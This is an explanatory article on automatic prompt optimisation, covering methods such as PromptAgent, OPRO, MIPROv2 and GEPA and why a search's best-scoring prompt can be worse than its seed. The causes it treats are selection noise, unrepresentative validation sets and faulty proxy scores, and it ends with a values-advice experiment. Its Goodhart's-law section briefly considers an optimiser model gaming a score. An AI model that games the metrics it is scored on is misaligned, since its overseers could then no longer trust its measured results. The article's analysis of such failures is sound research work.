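# When automatic prompt optimisation makes prompts worse, especially on value-laden tasks

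## How automatic prompt search works and what counts as a worse prompt

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program writes the instructions for a language model. A person supplies a first version of the prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the answers. The program then produces new versions, tries them on the examples and returns the one that scored best. People automate this because wording affects the answers in ways that are hard to guess. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested different opening sentences for the answers of Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step.", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." and 49.4% with a sentence that merged the two.

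The search usually finds a better prompt than the one a person started with, but sometimes it returns a worse one as its best result, which is called reverse optimisation. This decline is harder to spot on value-laden tasks, where a good answer depends on moral, social or personal values and reasonable people may disagree, because there is no agreed answer to check against.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report a small example in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, which introduced the optimiser MIPRO. One of their tasks was to predict from 13 clinical features whether a patient has heart disease. With a plain instruction that gave no criteria for the diagnosis, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, got 23.3% of the training examples and 26.8% of the test examples right. A search over new instructions written by GPT-3.5 raised training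 accuracy to 26.8% but lowered test accuracy to 25.8%.

These are averages over five runs, and a difference of one percentage point is small. Both prompts also performed poorly. Random guessing on a yes-or-no diagnosis would beat 27%, so many of the failures probably had little to do with medicine, and searching over worked examples instead of instructions raised test accuracy to 79.2%. The instruction search did more damage on Iris, a classic task of identifying a flower's species from its measurements, where test accuracy fell from 40.9% to 36.4%. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had also run that search from a prompt that accidentally misspelled a species name, and it started lower, at 32%, but finished much higher, at 56.7%.

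The search starts from the seed prompt, which is the baseline for every comparison. The target model carries out the task under the prompt, and the optimiser model proposes new versions of the prompt. In the heart-disease search, these were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 respectively. The optimiser model rewrites the prompt based on errors made on the feedback set, and scores on the validation set determine which prompt is kept. The test set is used for neither step, so only it can show how a prompt will do on new cases. The heart-disease search used one pool of training examples both to write instructions and to choose among them.

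*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) shows roughly how much it matters to keep test questions separate from those used in the search. It tested GPT-5 on LegalBench-Hearsay, which asks whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. When the optimiser had no access to the 64 test questions, the search raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47. When the same 64 questions served as feedback, the number rose to 61. This was a single run with an early variant of the optimiser, but a gain of 17 instead of 3 is hard to attribute to luck. The difference is called overfitting, a gain on the examples used in the search that does not carry over to new ones.

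### PromptAgent step by step

*PromptAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt writing as a planning problem. It models the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a chain of choices with states, actions that lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. A state is one version of the prompt, and an action is a written criticism of that version, which the paper calls error feedback.

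Producing an action starts with the target model (GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments) answering a batch of five training examples under the current prompt. If it gets them all right, the program draws more batches until an error turns up. The program then gives the optimiser model (GPT-4) the prompt and each failed question, with the answer given and the correct label, and asks it to explain, case by case, why the prompt led to the wrong answer and to list what could improve. In a second request, the program gives the optimiser the same errors, its own criticism and the chain of earlier prompts, and asks for a rewritten prompt, which becomes the next state. The reward is the target model's score under the new prompt on the validation set, a reserved set of typically 60 to 200 examples.

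Wang and colleagues trace one such chain on NCBI, a task of picking out disease names from biomedical sentences. The seed prompt was "Extract the disease or condition from the sentence, if any is mentioned." Its test score was 0.521 on F1, a measure that balances missed names against false ones. The criticism was that the model confused diseases with the genes associated with them, and a rewrite that warned against this scored 0.609. A rewrite with a warning about proteins, pathways and the word "locus" scored 0.622. The model then mistook the gene PAH for a disease, so the next rewrite named PAH as something to exclude, and it scored 0.645. Here the score rose with the added detail, but a prompt that accumulates details from its past mistakes could also easily overfit. Wang and colleagues note that some feedback adds details of single examples that are hard to generalise to the whole task,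 and they propose a wider search as the remedy.

Since each prompt admits many rewrites, the versions branch into a tree with the seed at its root. PromptAgent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that spends a limited number of trials on the branches that look most worthwhile, to decide where to grow it. It runs 12 rounds. Each begins at the seed and moves down the tree, choosing at every prompt the branch that maximises the UCT formula (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees):

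$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a'_t\in A(s_t)}\left(Q(s_t,a'_t)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(s_t)}{\mathcal{N}(\mathrm{ch}(s_t,a'_t))}}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt at depth $t$, and $A(s_t)$ is the set of criticisms already written for it. $Q(s_t,a'_t)$ estimates the future reward from following criticism $a'_t$, and $\mathrm{ch}(s_t,a'_t)$ is the rewritten prompt (the "child") that the criticism led to. $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of times the search has visited a given prompt. The constant $c$, which Wang and colleagues set to 2.5, determines how strongly the search favours less-visited branches.

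Suppose a prompt has had six visits. One of its rewrites has had four visits and has a $Q$ of 2.4, while another has had one visit and has a $Q$ of 1.9. With $\ln 6\approx 1.79$, the first rewrite totals 2.4 + 1.67 = 4.07 and the second 1.9 + 3.35 = 5.25. The search follows the second rewrite despite its lower $Q$ because it has had fewer visits.

On reaching a prompt with no rewrites yet, the program draws three batches of errors and writes one or two new prompts from each. It moves to the best-scoring of these, expands that one in the same way, and carries on to a fixed depth of 4, 6 or 8 rewrites depending on the setting. Past a depth of two it may stop early: when a prompt's reward drops below the average of its parent's and the seed's, or when it exceeds every reward seen so far. The rewards then flow back up the path:

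$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow\frac{R_1+R_2+\dots+R_M}{M}$$

$M$ is the number of explored paths that start from this step, and $R_j$ is the sum of the validation scores of the prompts along the $j$-th path. This sum is not divided by the length of the path, so six prompts at 0.7 count for more (4.2) than three prompts at 0.9 (2.7). During the search, $Q$ therefore partly measures how far a branch has been extended.

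PromptAgent uses a different rule to choose its final prompt. It takes the path with the highest average reward and returns the best-scoring prompt on it, which may not be the last prompt on the path or the best in the whole tree. Every path starts at the seed, so if the seed counts as a candidate, as the description implies, the returned prompt cannot score below it on the validation set. It could then be worse than the seed only on other examples or by another measure. Wang and colleagues also ran up to three settings of the search for each task and kept the one with the best final reward, which adds another round of selection on the same validation examples.

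### The original results

The 2024 paper covers 12 tasks with stored correct answers: six from BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of problems chosen because earlier models struggled with them), three biomedical tasks and three standard language-understanding tasks. The table gives GPT-3.5's test scores under the human-written prompt and under PromptAgent's. The scores are accuracies except for NCBI, which uses F1. The paper's "initial prompt" scores match the human-written row on all five tasks for which it reports both, so that row can be used as the seed prompt's scores.

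| Task | Test examples | Seed | PromptAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins (questions about a table) | 79 | 0.595 | 0.873 |
| Geometry (shapes from drawing code) | 200 | 0.227 | 0.670 |
| Epistemic (what follows from a belief) | 500 | 0.452 | 0.806 |
| Object counting | 500 | 0.612 | 0.860 |
| Temporal sequences | 500 | 0.720 | 0.934 |
| Causal judgement | 100 | 0.470 | 0.670 |
| NCBI (disease names) | 940 | 0.521 | 0.645 |
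| Biosses (similarity of biomedical sentences) | 40 | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| Med QA (medical questions) | 500 | 0.508 | 0.570 |
| Subj (subjective or objective text) | 1,000 | 0.517 | 0.806 |
| TREC (text classification) | 500 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| CB (whether one text implies another) | 56 | 0.714 | 0.911 |

PromptAgent's results show no reverse optimisation. The smallest gain, on Med QA, is about 31 more correct answers out of 500. PromptAgent also beat Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier optimiser that samples many prompts without studying errors, on all 12 tasks. It lost to only one baseline, on object counting, where a hand-written prompt with worked reasoning scored 0.960 and PromptAgent scored 0.860.

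One ablation points the other way. When Wang and colleagues ran the search for 16 rounds instead of 12, test accuracy fell on all three tasks they tried, which they attribute to overfitting. This is weak evidence, because the drops amount to only one example on CB, one on Biosses and three on Penguins. All three prompts still scored far above their seed prompts.

These results come from 2023 models, and the room for improvement has narrowed since. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (2025) tested three optimisers of this general kind on large models across four datasets and found only limited improvements, which were smaller for larger target models. When the true gain is small, the prompt the search selects can more easily turn out to be worse than the one it started from.

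### OPRO, MIPROv2 and GEPA

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), developed by Yang and colleagues, searches for better prompts using a record of past attempts. At each step, the optimiser model receives the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, listed from lowest to highest, along with three examples of the task, and writes eight new prompts. It gets no explanation of errors. OPRO uses accuracy on the training examples both to decide which prompts stay on the list and to choose the final one. By default, it doesn't use a separate validation set.

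MIPROv2 is the later version of MIPRO, the optimiser from the heart-disease example. The original design, by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, proposes and chooses prompts in separate stages. First, the optimiser model writes a fixed set of instructions from a summary of the data and the program, and the system collects worked examples from the target model's own successful answers. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of instruction and examples will do well, tests them on small random batches and updates its predictions. At intervals, the most promising combinations are tested on the whole training set, and the one with the highest full score is chosen. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the seed prompt will be among those tested on the whole set. This may be why the Iris search returned prompts that did worse than the seed even on the training examples, at 40.8% against 46.4%.

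GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is closer to PromptAgent. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set and starts with a pool that contains only the seed. At each step, the target model runs one prompt from the pool on a small batch of feedback examples. The optimiser model receives the record of that run, with any written explanation of the score, and rewrites the prompt. A rewrite enters the pool only if it beats its parent on the same batch, and GEPA then scores it on the whole validation set. To pick the next parent, GEPA finds the prompts that score best on each validation example, drops any that another prompt dominates on all examples, and draws at random from the rest, with better odds for prompts that score best on many examples. It finally returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. The seed stays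 in the pool, so here too the returned prompt cannot have a lower recorded validation score than the seed.

### Three outcomes of a search

To find out whether a search made a prompt worse, one runs the seed and the winner on the same test examples, with the same target model and the same scoring. Write $P_0$ for the seed and $\hat P$ for the winner, and let $V$ and $T$ stand for average scores on the validation and test sets. The two gains are

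$$\Delta_V=V(\hat P)-V(P_0),\qquad \Delta_T=T(\hat P)-T(P_0).$$

Reverse optimisation means $\Delta_T<0$. The search records only $\Delta_V$. The design of PromptAgent and GEPA almost guarantees that $\Delta_V$ is zero or more, so a positive value alone is weak evidence that the prompt has improved.

The score may itself be a proxy score, a stand-in for what people want. It may come from a judge, meaning a language model that marks answers in place of people or of an exact check. A winner can then beat its seed on fresh examples by the judge's marks and still be worse by the true aim. This also counts as reverse optimisation, and detecting it takes a second measure that the search did not use.

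The mildest disappointment is a real gain that is smaller than the gain on the validation set ($0<\Delta_T<\Delta_V$). *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports an example in which the search chose among prompts using 24 tasks. On 500 test tasks, whose topics were not used in the optimisation, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24. The paper attributes the difference to choosing prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge. The chosen prompt was still better on average, though scores fell on 147 test tasks and rose on 287. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern for OPRO. Training accuracies were often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracies, but most of the winning prompts still beat human-written ones.

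Other searches barely change the score they are trying to raise ($\Delta_T\approx 0$). In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a preregistered study, that score failed to rise on the test set in 17 of 54 runs. Thirteen of those runs were on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions, where the initial prompt already scored 0.908 and had little room to improve. The average change for optimisers that ran there without extra constraints was between −0.9 and +0.1 points. The count of 17 includes both flat results and falls, so it is an upper limit on the number of runs in which the score fell.

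Reverse optimisation is named for a loss against the seed ($\Delta_T<0$), which is hard to distinguish from no gain because the same prompt can score differently from run to run. When *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* re-ran an unchanged prompt on 42 test items, one answer flipped from right to wrong. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, an identical prompt solved four and then three, a fall of 3.3 points. The one-point drop on heart disease is therefore weak evidence of a loss, even as an average of five runs. The 4.5-point drop on Iris is stronger evidence, especially because the training score also fell. Losses also occur on tasks about values, as *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports for a prompt optimised by MIPROv2.

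The choice of seed affects all three verdicts. OPRO often starts from an empty prompt, which is easy to beat. With Google's text-bison as the target model, the empty prompt scored 56.8% on the GSM8K test set, the best prompt GPT-4 wrote for it scored 62.7%, and "Let's think step by step." scored 64.4%. The search improved on its seed but did worse than a simple handwritten prompt, which is a reason to doubt the search but is not reverse optimisation. Some comparisons have no seed. *promptolution* (2025) ran several optimisers on GSM8K and on SST-5, a sentiment-classification dataset, starting each from a task description alone, and then compared the winning prompts with unoptimised ones. All had a substantial advantage except those from GEPA on SST-5 and OPRO on GSM8K. This comparison helps in deciding whether to use an optimiser, but it does not show that a search made its starting prompt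 worse.

### Why transfer is a different comparison

Optimised prompts can also do worse when people move them to another model, but this is a different failure from doing worse on the model they were optimised for. Wang and colleagues tested the prompts they had optimised for GPT-3.5 on two other models. On GPT-4, none of the 12 did worse than the human-written prompt. On PaLM 2, a weaker model, three did. For two of them the difference was a percentage point or less, but on TREC accuracy fell from 0.380 with the human prompt to 0.230 with PromptAgent's. On GPT-3.5, PromptAgent's prompt had raised TREC accuracy from 0.742 to 0.886.

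The same prompt is therefore a large improvement for the model used in the search and a large loss for a model that wasn't. The search improved the prompt for TREC on the first model, but instructions fitted to that model did not suit the other. Wang and colleagues had warned that less advanced models might not cope with long expert-style prompts. They also ran the search with PaLM 2 as the target on three tasks, and performance improved on each. On CB, the prompt optimised for PaLM 2 reached 0.839, against 0.732 for the one transferred from GPT-3.5 and 0.571 for the seed. *Rethinking Prompt Optimization* (2025) also finds that simply moving prompts between models often degrades performance, and attributes this to the loss of critical instructions.

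Testing a prompt on a different task raises the same difficulty. The prompt that OPRO found for PaLM 2-L on GSM8K scored 54.3% on AQuA, another set of maths problems, against 44.1% for the seed. If it had done badly there, the result would have shown how far the two sets of problems differ, but not whether the search had improved the prompt for GSM8K. Only a comparison that keeps the target model and the task fixed can show that the search caused a loss.

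## Why the best-scoring prompt can be worse than the original

GEPA keeps the seed prompt among its candidates, so by its own validation scores it can do no worse than return the seed unchanged. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. With Qwen3.8-27B as the target model, GEPA selected the seed, and the "optimised" results matched the baseline exactly.

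*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes two ways to choose which candidates get a full validation, and one of them lacks this protection, as MIPROv2 does. It uses a small neural network to predict which prompts will do well, and it may never validate the initial prompt. The other validates the initial prompt first and picks the rest at random. If a search does validate the initial prompt but still returns a prompt that is really worse, the validation scores ranked the two in the wrong order.

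It helps to split the change into parts. Let $U$ stand for how well a prompt serves the true aim on the cases it meets in use, measured on the same scale as the validation score $V$ and the test score $T$, and let $\Delta_U$ be the winner's gain over the seed on that measure. Then

$$\Delta_U=\Delta_V-(\Delta_V-\Delta_T)-(\Delta_T-\Delta_U).$$

The true change always equals the validation gain $\Delta_V$, minus the amount lost on the test set, minus the amount lost between the test metric and the true aim. Since $\Delta_V$ is zero or more, the chosen prompt is truly worse than the original only if the two losses together exceed $\Delta_V$.

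*SPLICE* (2026) reports a prompt search on the sentiment dataset SST-5 in which a gain of 5.9 points on validation shrank to 0.1 on the test set. The winning prompt scored 59.9% on validation and 56.3% on the test set, while the seed prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%. The winner's validation score was 3.6 points above its test score, and the seed's was 2.2 points below, so both good luck for the winner and bad luck for the seed inflated the validation gain.

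Three problems can contribute to the two bracketed terms. Selection noise, meaning luck in the validation scores, affects the first. A faulty proxy affects the second, because the test set normally uses the same metric as the search. A difference between the validation cases and the cases in use can affect either term. It affects the first if the test cases come from real use, since the loss then appears in the test score. If the test cases come from the same pool as the validation cases, it affects the second, and the loss stays hidden until people use the prompt.

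### Selection noise

A prompt's validation score comes from a limited number of cases, so it depends partly on luck. The prompt with the highest score is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes the bias to using the same labelled cases both to choose a prompt and to report its performance. The bias arises even though the model's weights stay fixed, and it also arises when researchers choose among versions of a questionnaire.

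Suppose the seed truly gets 80% of cases right and the search writes 30 rewrites that all truly get 77%. Any replacement then costs three points. The search scores each prompt on 100 cases, and the errors in the scores are independent. The standard error of a rewrite's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times 0.23}{100}}\approx 0.042,$$

or 4.2 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best rewrite should show about 77 + 2.04 × 4.2 = 85.6%. The seed should show 80%. In more than eight searches out of ten, the seed would lose its place to a worse prompt.

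Generating fewer rewrites reduces the problem only slowly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the corresponding multiplier as about 1.77 for 16 candidates and 1.03 for four, so even the best of four would show 81.3% on average. A single candidate can mislead too. If a rewrite is truly worse than the seed by one standard error of the measured difference, its measured change is still correct on average. But the search keeps the rewrite only when it appears better, which happens about one time in six. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors, so the harmful rewrite looks like an improvement of about half a standard error.

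Real searches usually score all prompts on the same validation cases, which weakens the effect. If the set happens to contain many easy cases, every prompt scores high and the ranking stays the same. Hu and Tang write the measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the current prompt as

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error that all the rewrites share (they face the same cases and the same rival) and $\eta_k$ is the rewrite's own error. Only $\eta_k$ lets one rewrite pull ahead of the others by luck. It tends to be small when the prompts give similar answers, because a case that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the measured difference.

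In the example, suppose each rewrite changes the result on 15 of 100 cases, losing nine and gaining six. Hu and Tang found that roughly half of the error variance was shared. If the same is true here, the error specific to each rewrite has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the best of 30 rewrites has an average measured gain of 2.6 points instead of 5.6. If the rewrites change only five results in 100, the average measured gain is 0.2 points. In every version of the example, the true change is a loss of three points.

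The example assumes that the rewrites are worse than the seed, which is reasonable if the seed is already decent. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they started from.

The assumption that all 30 rewrites are equally good matters more. If their true quality varies, a high score is partly deserved. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true gains and $e$ that of their own errors. In Hu and Tang's model, the share of the winner's lead over the average rewrite that is real is

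$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

When all the rewrites are equally good, $s$ is zero and the best-scoring rewrite's lead over the average is all luck. With $s$ at 3 points and $e$ at 2.7, about 55% of the lead is real. The best of 30 rewrites then scores 8.3 points above the average rewrite but is really 4.5 points better. Since the average rewrite is three points below the seed, the winner really improves on the seed by 1.5 points, while the search records a gain of 5.3.

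The winner's curse inflates the reported gain in nearly every search, but it causes a real loss only when the rewrites are mostly worse than the seed and differ little in quality. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* fits this pattern, as 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on validation cases and still gained 5.2 on test cases. A loss can also occur where the average result is a gain. Hu and Tang ran MIPROv2 on classifying bank customers' queries with only 16 validation cases, and it returned prompts that seemed five points better than the seed but were 1.6 points worse.

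In Hu and Tang's model, if a search draws fresh validation cases each round and its rewrites are all equally harmful, the prompt gets steadily worse over repeated rounds while every accepted change scores as an improvement. Most searches reuse the same cases, so a prompt that won by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites must beat that score. This may prevent further bad changes, or it may keep a mediocre prompt in place. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate its effect.

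Some of this luck comes from random variation in the model's answers, which repeated runs average out. The rest comes from which cases ended up in the validation set, and running the same prompt on them again doesn't remove it. *BayesPO* (2026) describes an extreme case with only six optimisation examples. The optimised prompt fitted them much better than the comparison prompt did, but its accuracy on the full test set was 49%, against 81% for the comparison prompt. The optimised prompt contained a specific rule about length that probably suited the six examples by accident, and running it on them again would have confirmed the good fit.

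### Validation cases that differ from use

Even a precise validation score can be misleading if the validation questions differ from the ones users send. Suppose a rewrite gains four points on short questions and loses ten on long ones. If 90% of the validation questions are short, its validation score changes by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points. If users send short and long questions equally often, its score on their questions changes by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 points.

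A rewritten prompt can score higher than the original and still be worse for users, even if the metric is perfect and the higher score isn't due to chance. This happens when the validation set has a different mix of questions from the one users send. The rewrite is better on the validation mix, so a test set from the same source would also show an improvement.

### A faulty proxy

The score may reward something other than quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. A model produces the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

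Across the model's ordinary outputs this reward looks excellent. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, because the first output beats the second on both measures and the third hardly ever appears. But the third has the highest reward. Without optimisation the average true quality is

$$0.49\times 0.9+0.49\times 0.6+0.02\times 0.4=0.743,$$

and choosing the output with the maximum reward lowers it to 0.4.

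Gans uses the example to study training, where stronger optimisation shifts more probability to the third output. The same numbers can be applied to a search if the three outputs are treated as three kinds of prompt. Suppose the search draws candidates with the stated probabilities, measures their rewards without error, and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Candidates drawn | Average reward of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
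|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 30 | 0.629 | 0.673 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A short search helps because it usually finds the first kind of prompt and rarely finds the third. A search over 30 candidates finds the third nearly half the time, and its average result is worse than a single random draw. Yet the reward rises with each row of the table. This is over-optimisation, and it happens here even though the scores have no noise and the cases don't change. If a search were seeded with the first kind of prompt, quality would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 as soon as it found the third.

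### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any measure that stops working when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this.

In regressional Goodhart, the general form of the winner's curse, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height is related to ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

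In their simple model, however, a higher measure still means a higher expected value of the goal, so the top scorer remains the best bet even if it disappoints. The noise example ends in a loss because the seed and the rewrites differ in a way the search ignores: the average rewrite is worse. A search that knew this would demand a larger lead before replacing the seed. For independent errors, Hu and Tang derive the threshold

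$$\tau^{*}=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a rewrite, $s$ is the spread of the true effects and $e$ is now the standard error of a measured gain. If the average rewrite costs three points and both $s$ and $e$ are three points, the search should accept only measured gains above three points. If $s$ is one point, the threshold is 27 points and the search should almost never replace the seed. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat, for this kind of reason. In practice $\mu$ and $s$ are hard to know, and the calibrated rules that Hu and Tang tested did no better over whole runs than simply keeping whichever prompt scored higher.

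In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Gans's third output fits this description, since the reward tracks quality among common outputs but fails on a rare one. A difference between the validation questions and users' questions fits less closely. It also means relying on a relationship outside the range where someone checked it, but the difference would exist even if the search had tried only one rewrite.

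Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimiser changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length. A prompt that demands long answers would then raise the score without adding information. The proxy is faulty here too, but the fault appears because the prompt changes length directly.

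Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps legendary story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An optimiser model told to raise a score is in a somewhat similar position. But a search can select prompts that exploit the score without any such agent, by keeping the highest scorer. A winning prompt that exploits the score is therefore weak evidence that the optimiser model was trying to game the metric.

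How much harm a proxy does also depends on how large its rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. For prompt search, this suggests that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its scores are safe to optimise. A few badly overrated prompts can matter more, because the search selects for high scores.

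### How to tell the causes apart

The causes respond differently to a larger validation set and to a better judge.

| Cause | More validation cases from the same source | A better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | The inflated part of the gain shrinks, and any loss it causes fades | Helps only if the marks become less erratic |
| Validation cases unlike those in use | The loss remains | The loss remains |
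| Faulty proxy | The loss remains and may grow | The loss shrinks if the judge stops overrating the winner |

Selection noise falls with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve it. With about 820 cases, the best of 30 rewrites in the example with independent errors would still match the seed's 80% on average. More cases also reduced the overestimate in Hu and Tang's experiments, where the final selection score exceeded accuracy on unused cases by 13 to 20 points with 16 cases and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

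When the proxy is faulty, testing on more cases can do harm. In Gans's example, the third output is worse than the first but leads it by 0.02 in reward. Suppose the marks vary independently from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.2. A search comparing the two outputs then picks the third 76% of the time with 100 cases, and almost always with 1,600. Improving the judge slightly, by raising the weight of true quality in the reward from 0.60 to 0.62, puts the first output ahead. But a larger search could find another output that the improved judge overrates.

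These comparisons work only if the rest of the search stays the same. A larger validation set uses up the budget faster, so the search tries fewer prompts, which by itself reduces the winner's curse. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA a budget of 1,000 scored answers, the version with 256 validation cases found only three candidates and rewrote prompts a tenth as often as the version with 16 cases.

Giummarra and colleagues directly tested how much gain luck could produce. They took the case-by-case score differences between a winning prompt and its seed, shifted them so that their average was zero, and flipped their signs at random. They kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the real search had tried, and repeated this 20,000 times. For a GEPA search on HotpotQA with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target, luck alone typically produced a gain of 2.6 points. The real validation gain was 1.3 points,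 and it did not carry over to the test set. On a set of maths problems, luck produced more than 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations. The real gain there was 6.0 points, and the test score rose too. The simulation treats candidates as independent, which real rewrites are not, and it cannot detect a faulty proxy.

The predictions can also cast doubt on an explanation. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), GEPA wrote and selected prompts on the same pool of simulated telecom-support tasks, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 19.2% to 17.5%. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. If overfitting were the main cause, using a separate validation set should have helped, but accuracy was then 15.8%. Scores varied by four to five points between runs, so either fall could be noise, and overfitting to the pool is at best part of the explanation.

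## Experiments on value-laden tasks

No known primary source supports the claim that PromptAgent's prompts score below its seed prompt on value-laden tasks, or documents the first use of the term "reverse optimisation". The 12 tasks on which Wang and colleagues tested PromptAgent all had stored correct answers, so its gains there are weak evidence of how it performs on value-laden tasks. Researchers have tested two other optimisers on values. MIPROv2 produced a worse prompt than the one it started from, while OPRO's prompts scored better than unoptimised ones.

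### A loss with MIPROv2

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tests whether the advice a language model gives matches the values it professes. The researchers assembled 4,941 dilemmas in which someone asks for advice, and rewrote them to remove explicit mentions of values. They use the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

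For each dilemma, the model first rates whether the advice should encourage each value (+1), discourage it (−1) or stay neutral (0). It then writes the advice, either straight away (the "fast" condition) or after four steps of written reasoning (the "slow" condition). A judge scores the advice in two stages. GPT-4.1-mini identifies the values the advice depends on, then GPT-4.1 rates whether the final recommendation favours each one (+1), opposes it (−1) or does neither (0). Values the advice doesn't depend on also score 0.

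Merely mentioning a value therefore scores 0. In the examples given to the judge, "Prioritize your safety, even if it limits your freedom" scores +1 for security, but advice to "reflect on your own aspirations and weigh them against others' expectations" scores 0 for self-direction because it recommends nothing definite.

Two measures compare the stated values with those in the advice. Macro-F1 calculates an F1 score separately for +1, 0 and −1 and averages the three. The other measure is a distance,

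$$\bar D=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|v_k-a_k|,$$

where $K=10$, $v_k$ is the stated label for value $k$ and $a_k$ is the label of the advice. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means that the advice opposes the stated position on every value.

The seed was a hand-written prompt that defined the ten values, told the model to be decisive and set format rules. MIPROv2 searched for a prompt with a higher macro-F1, using GPT-4o-mini as both optimiser and target. It tried 10 candidates over 12 trials, using 25 dilemmas in batches of four. It added no worked examples, so any change came from the instructions alone. The researchers then compared the seed and the selected prompt on 25 other dilemmas.

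| Condition and measure | Hand-written prompt | After MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, macro-F1 (higher is better) | 0.4273 | 0.3848 |
| Fast, distance (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.194 |
| Slow, macro-F1 (higher is better) | 0.3759 | 0.3762 |

The slow prompt hardly changed, but the fast one got worse on both measures. Its advice moved only slightly further from the stated values. Multiplying the distance by 20 converts it to steps on the three-point scale, which gives an increase from an average of 3.60 to 3.88 steps per dilemma. Over 25 dilemmas, that adds about seven steps across 250 labels.

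The fall in macro-F1 looks more serious. In the paper's main experiments, on four other models, random labels scored about 0.30. Against that baseline, the hand-written prompt was about 0.13 above chance, and the optimised prompt lost a third of that margin. The two measures can differ this much because macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, so a few changed labels can change it a lot.

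With 25 dilemmas, some of the fall could be luck. The paper gives no spread for the fast scores, but the slow scores had standard deviations across dilemmas of 0.0955 and 0.0801. If the fast scores varied as much, the standard error of the difference would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0955^2+0.0801^2}{25}}\approx 0.025,$$

and the fall of 0.0425 would be 1.7 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since both prompts faced the same dilemmas. The judge adds errors of its own. It agreed with human annotators at about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while two people agreed with each other at 0.81. The result is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of reverse optimisation.

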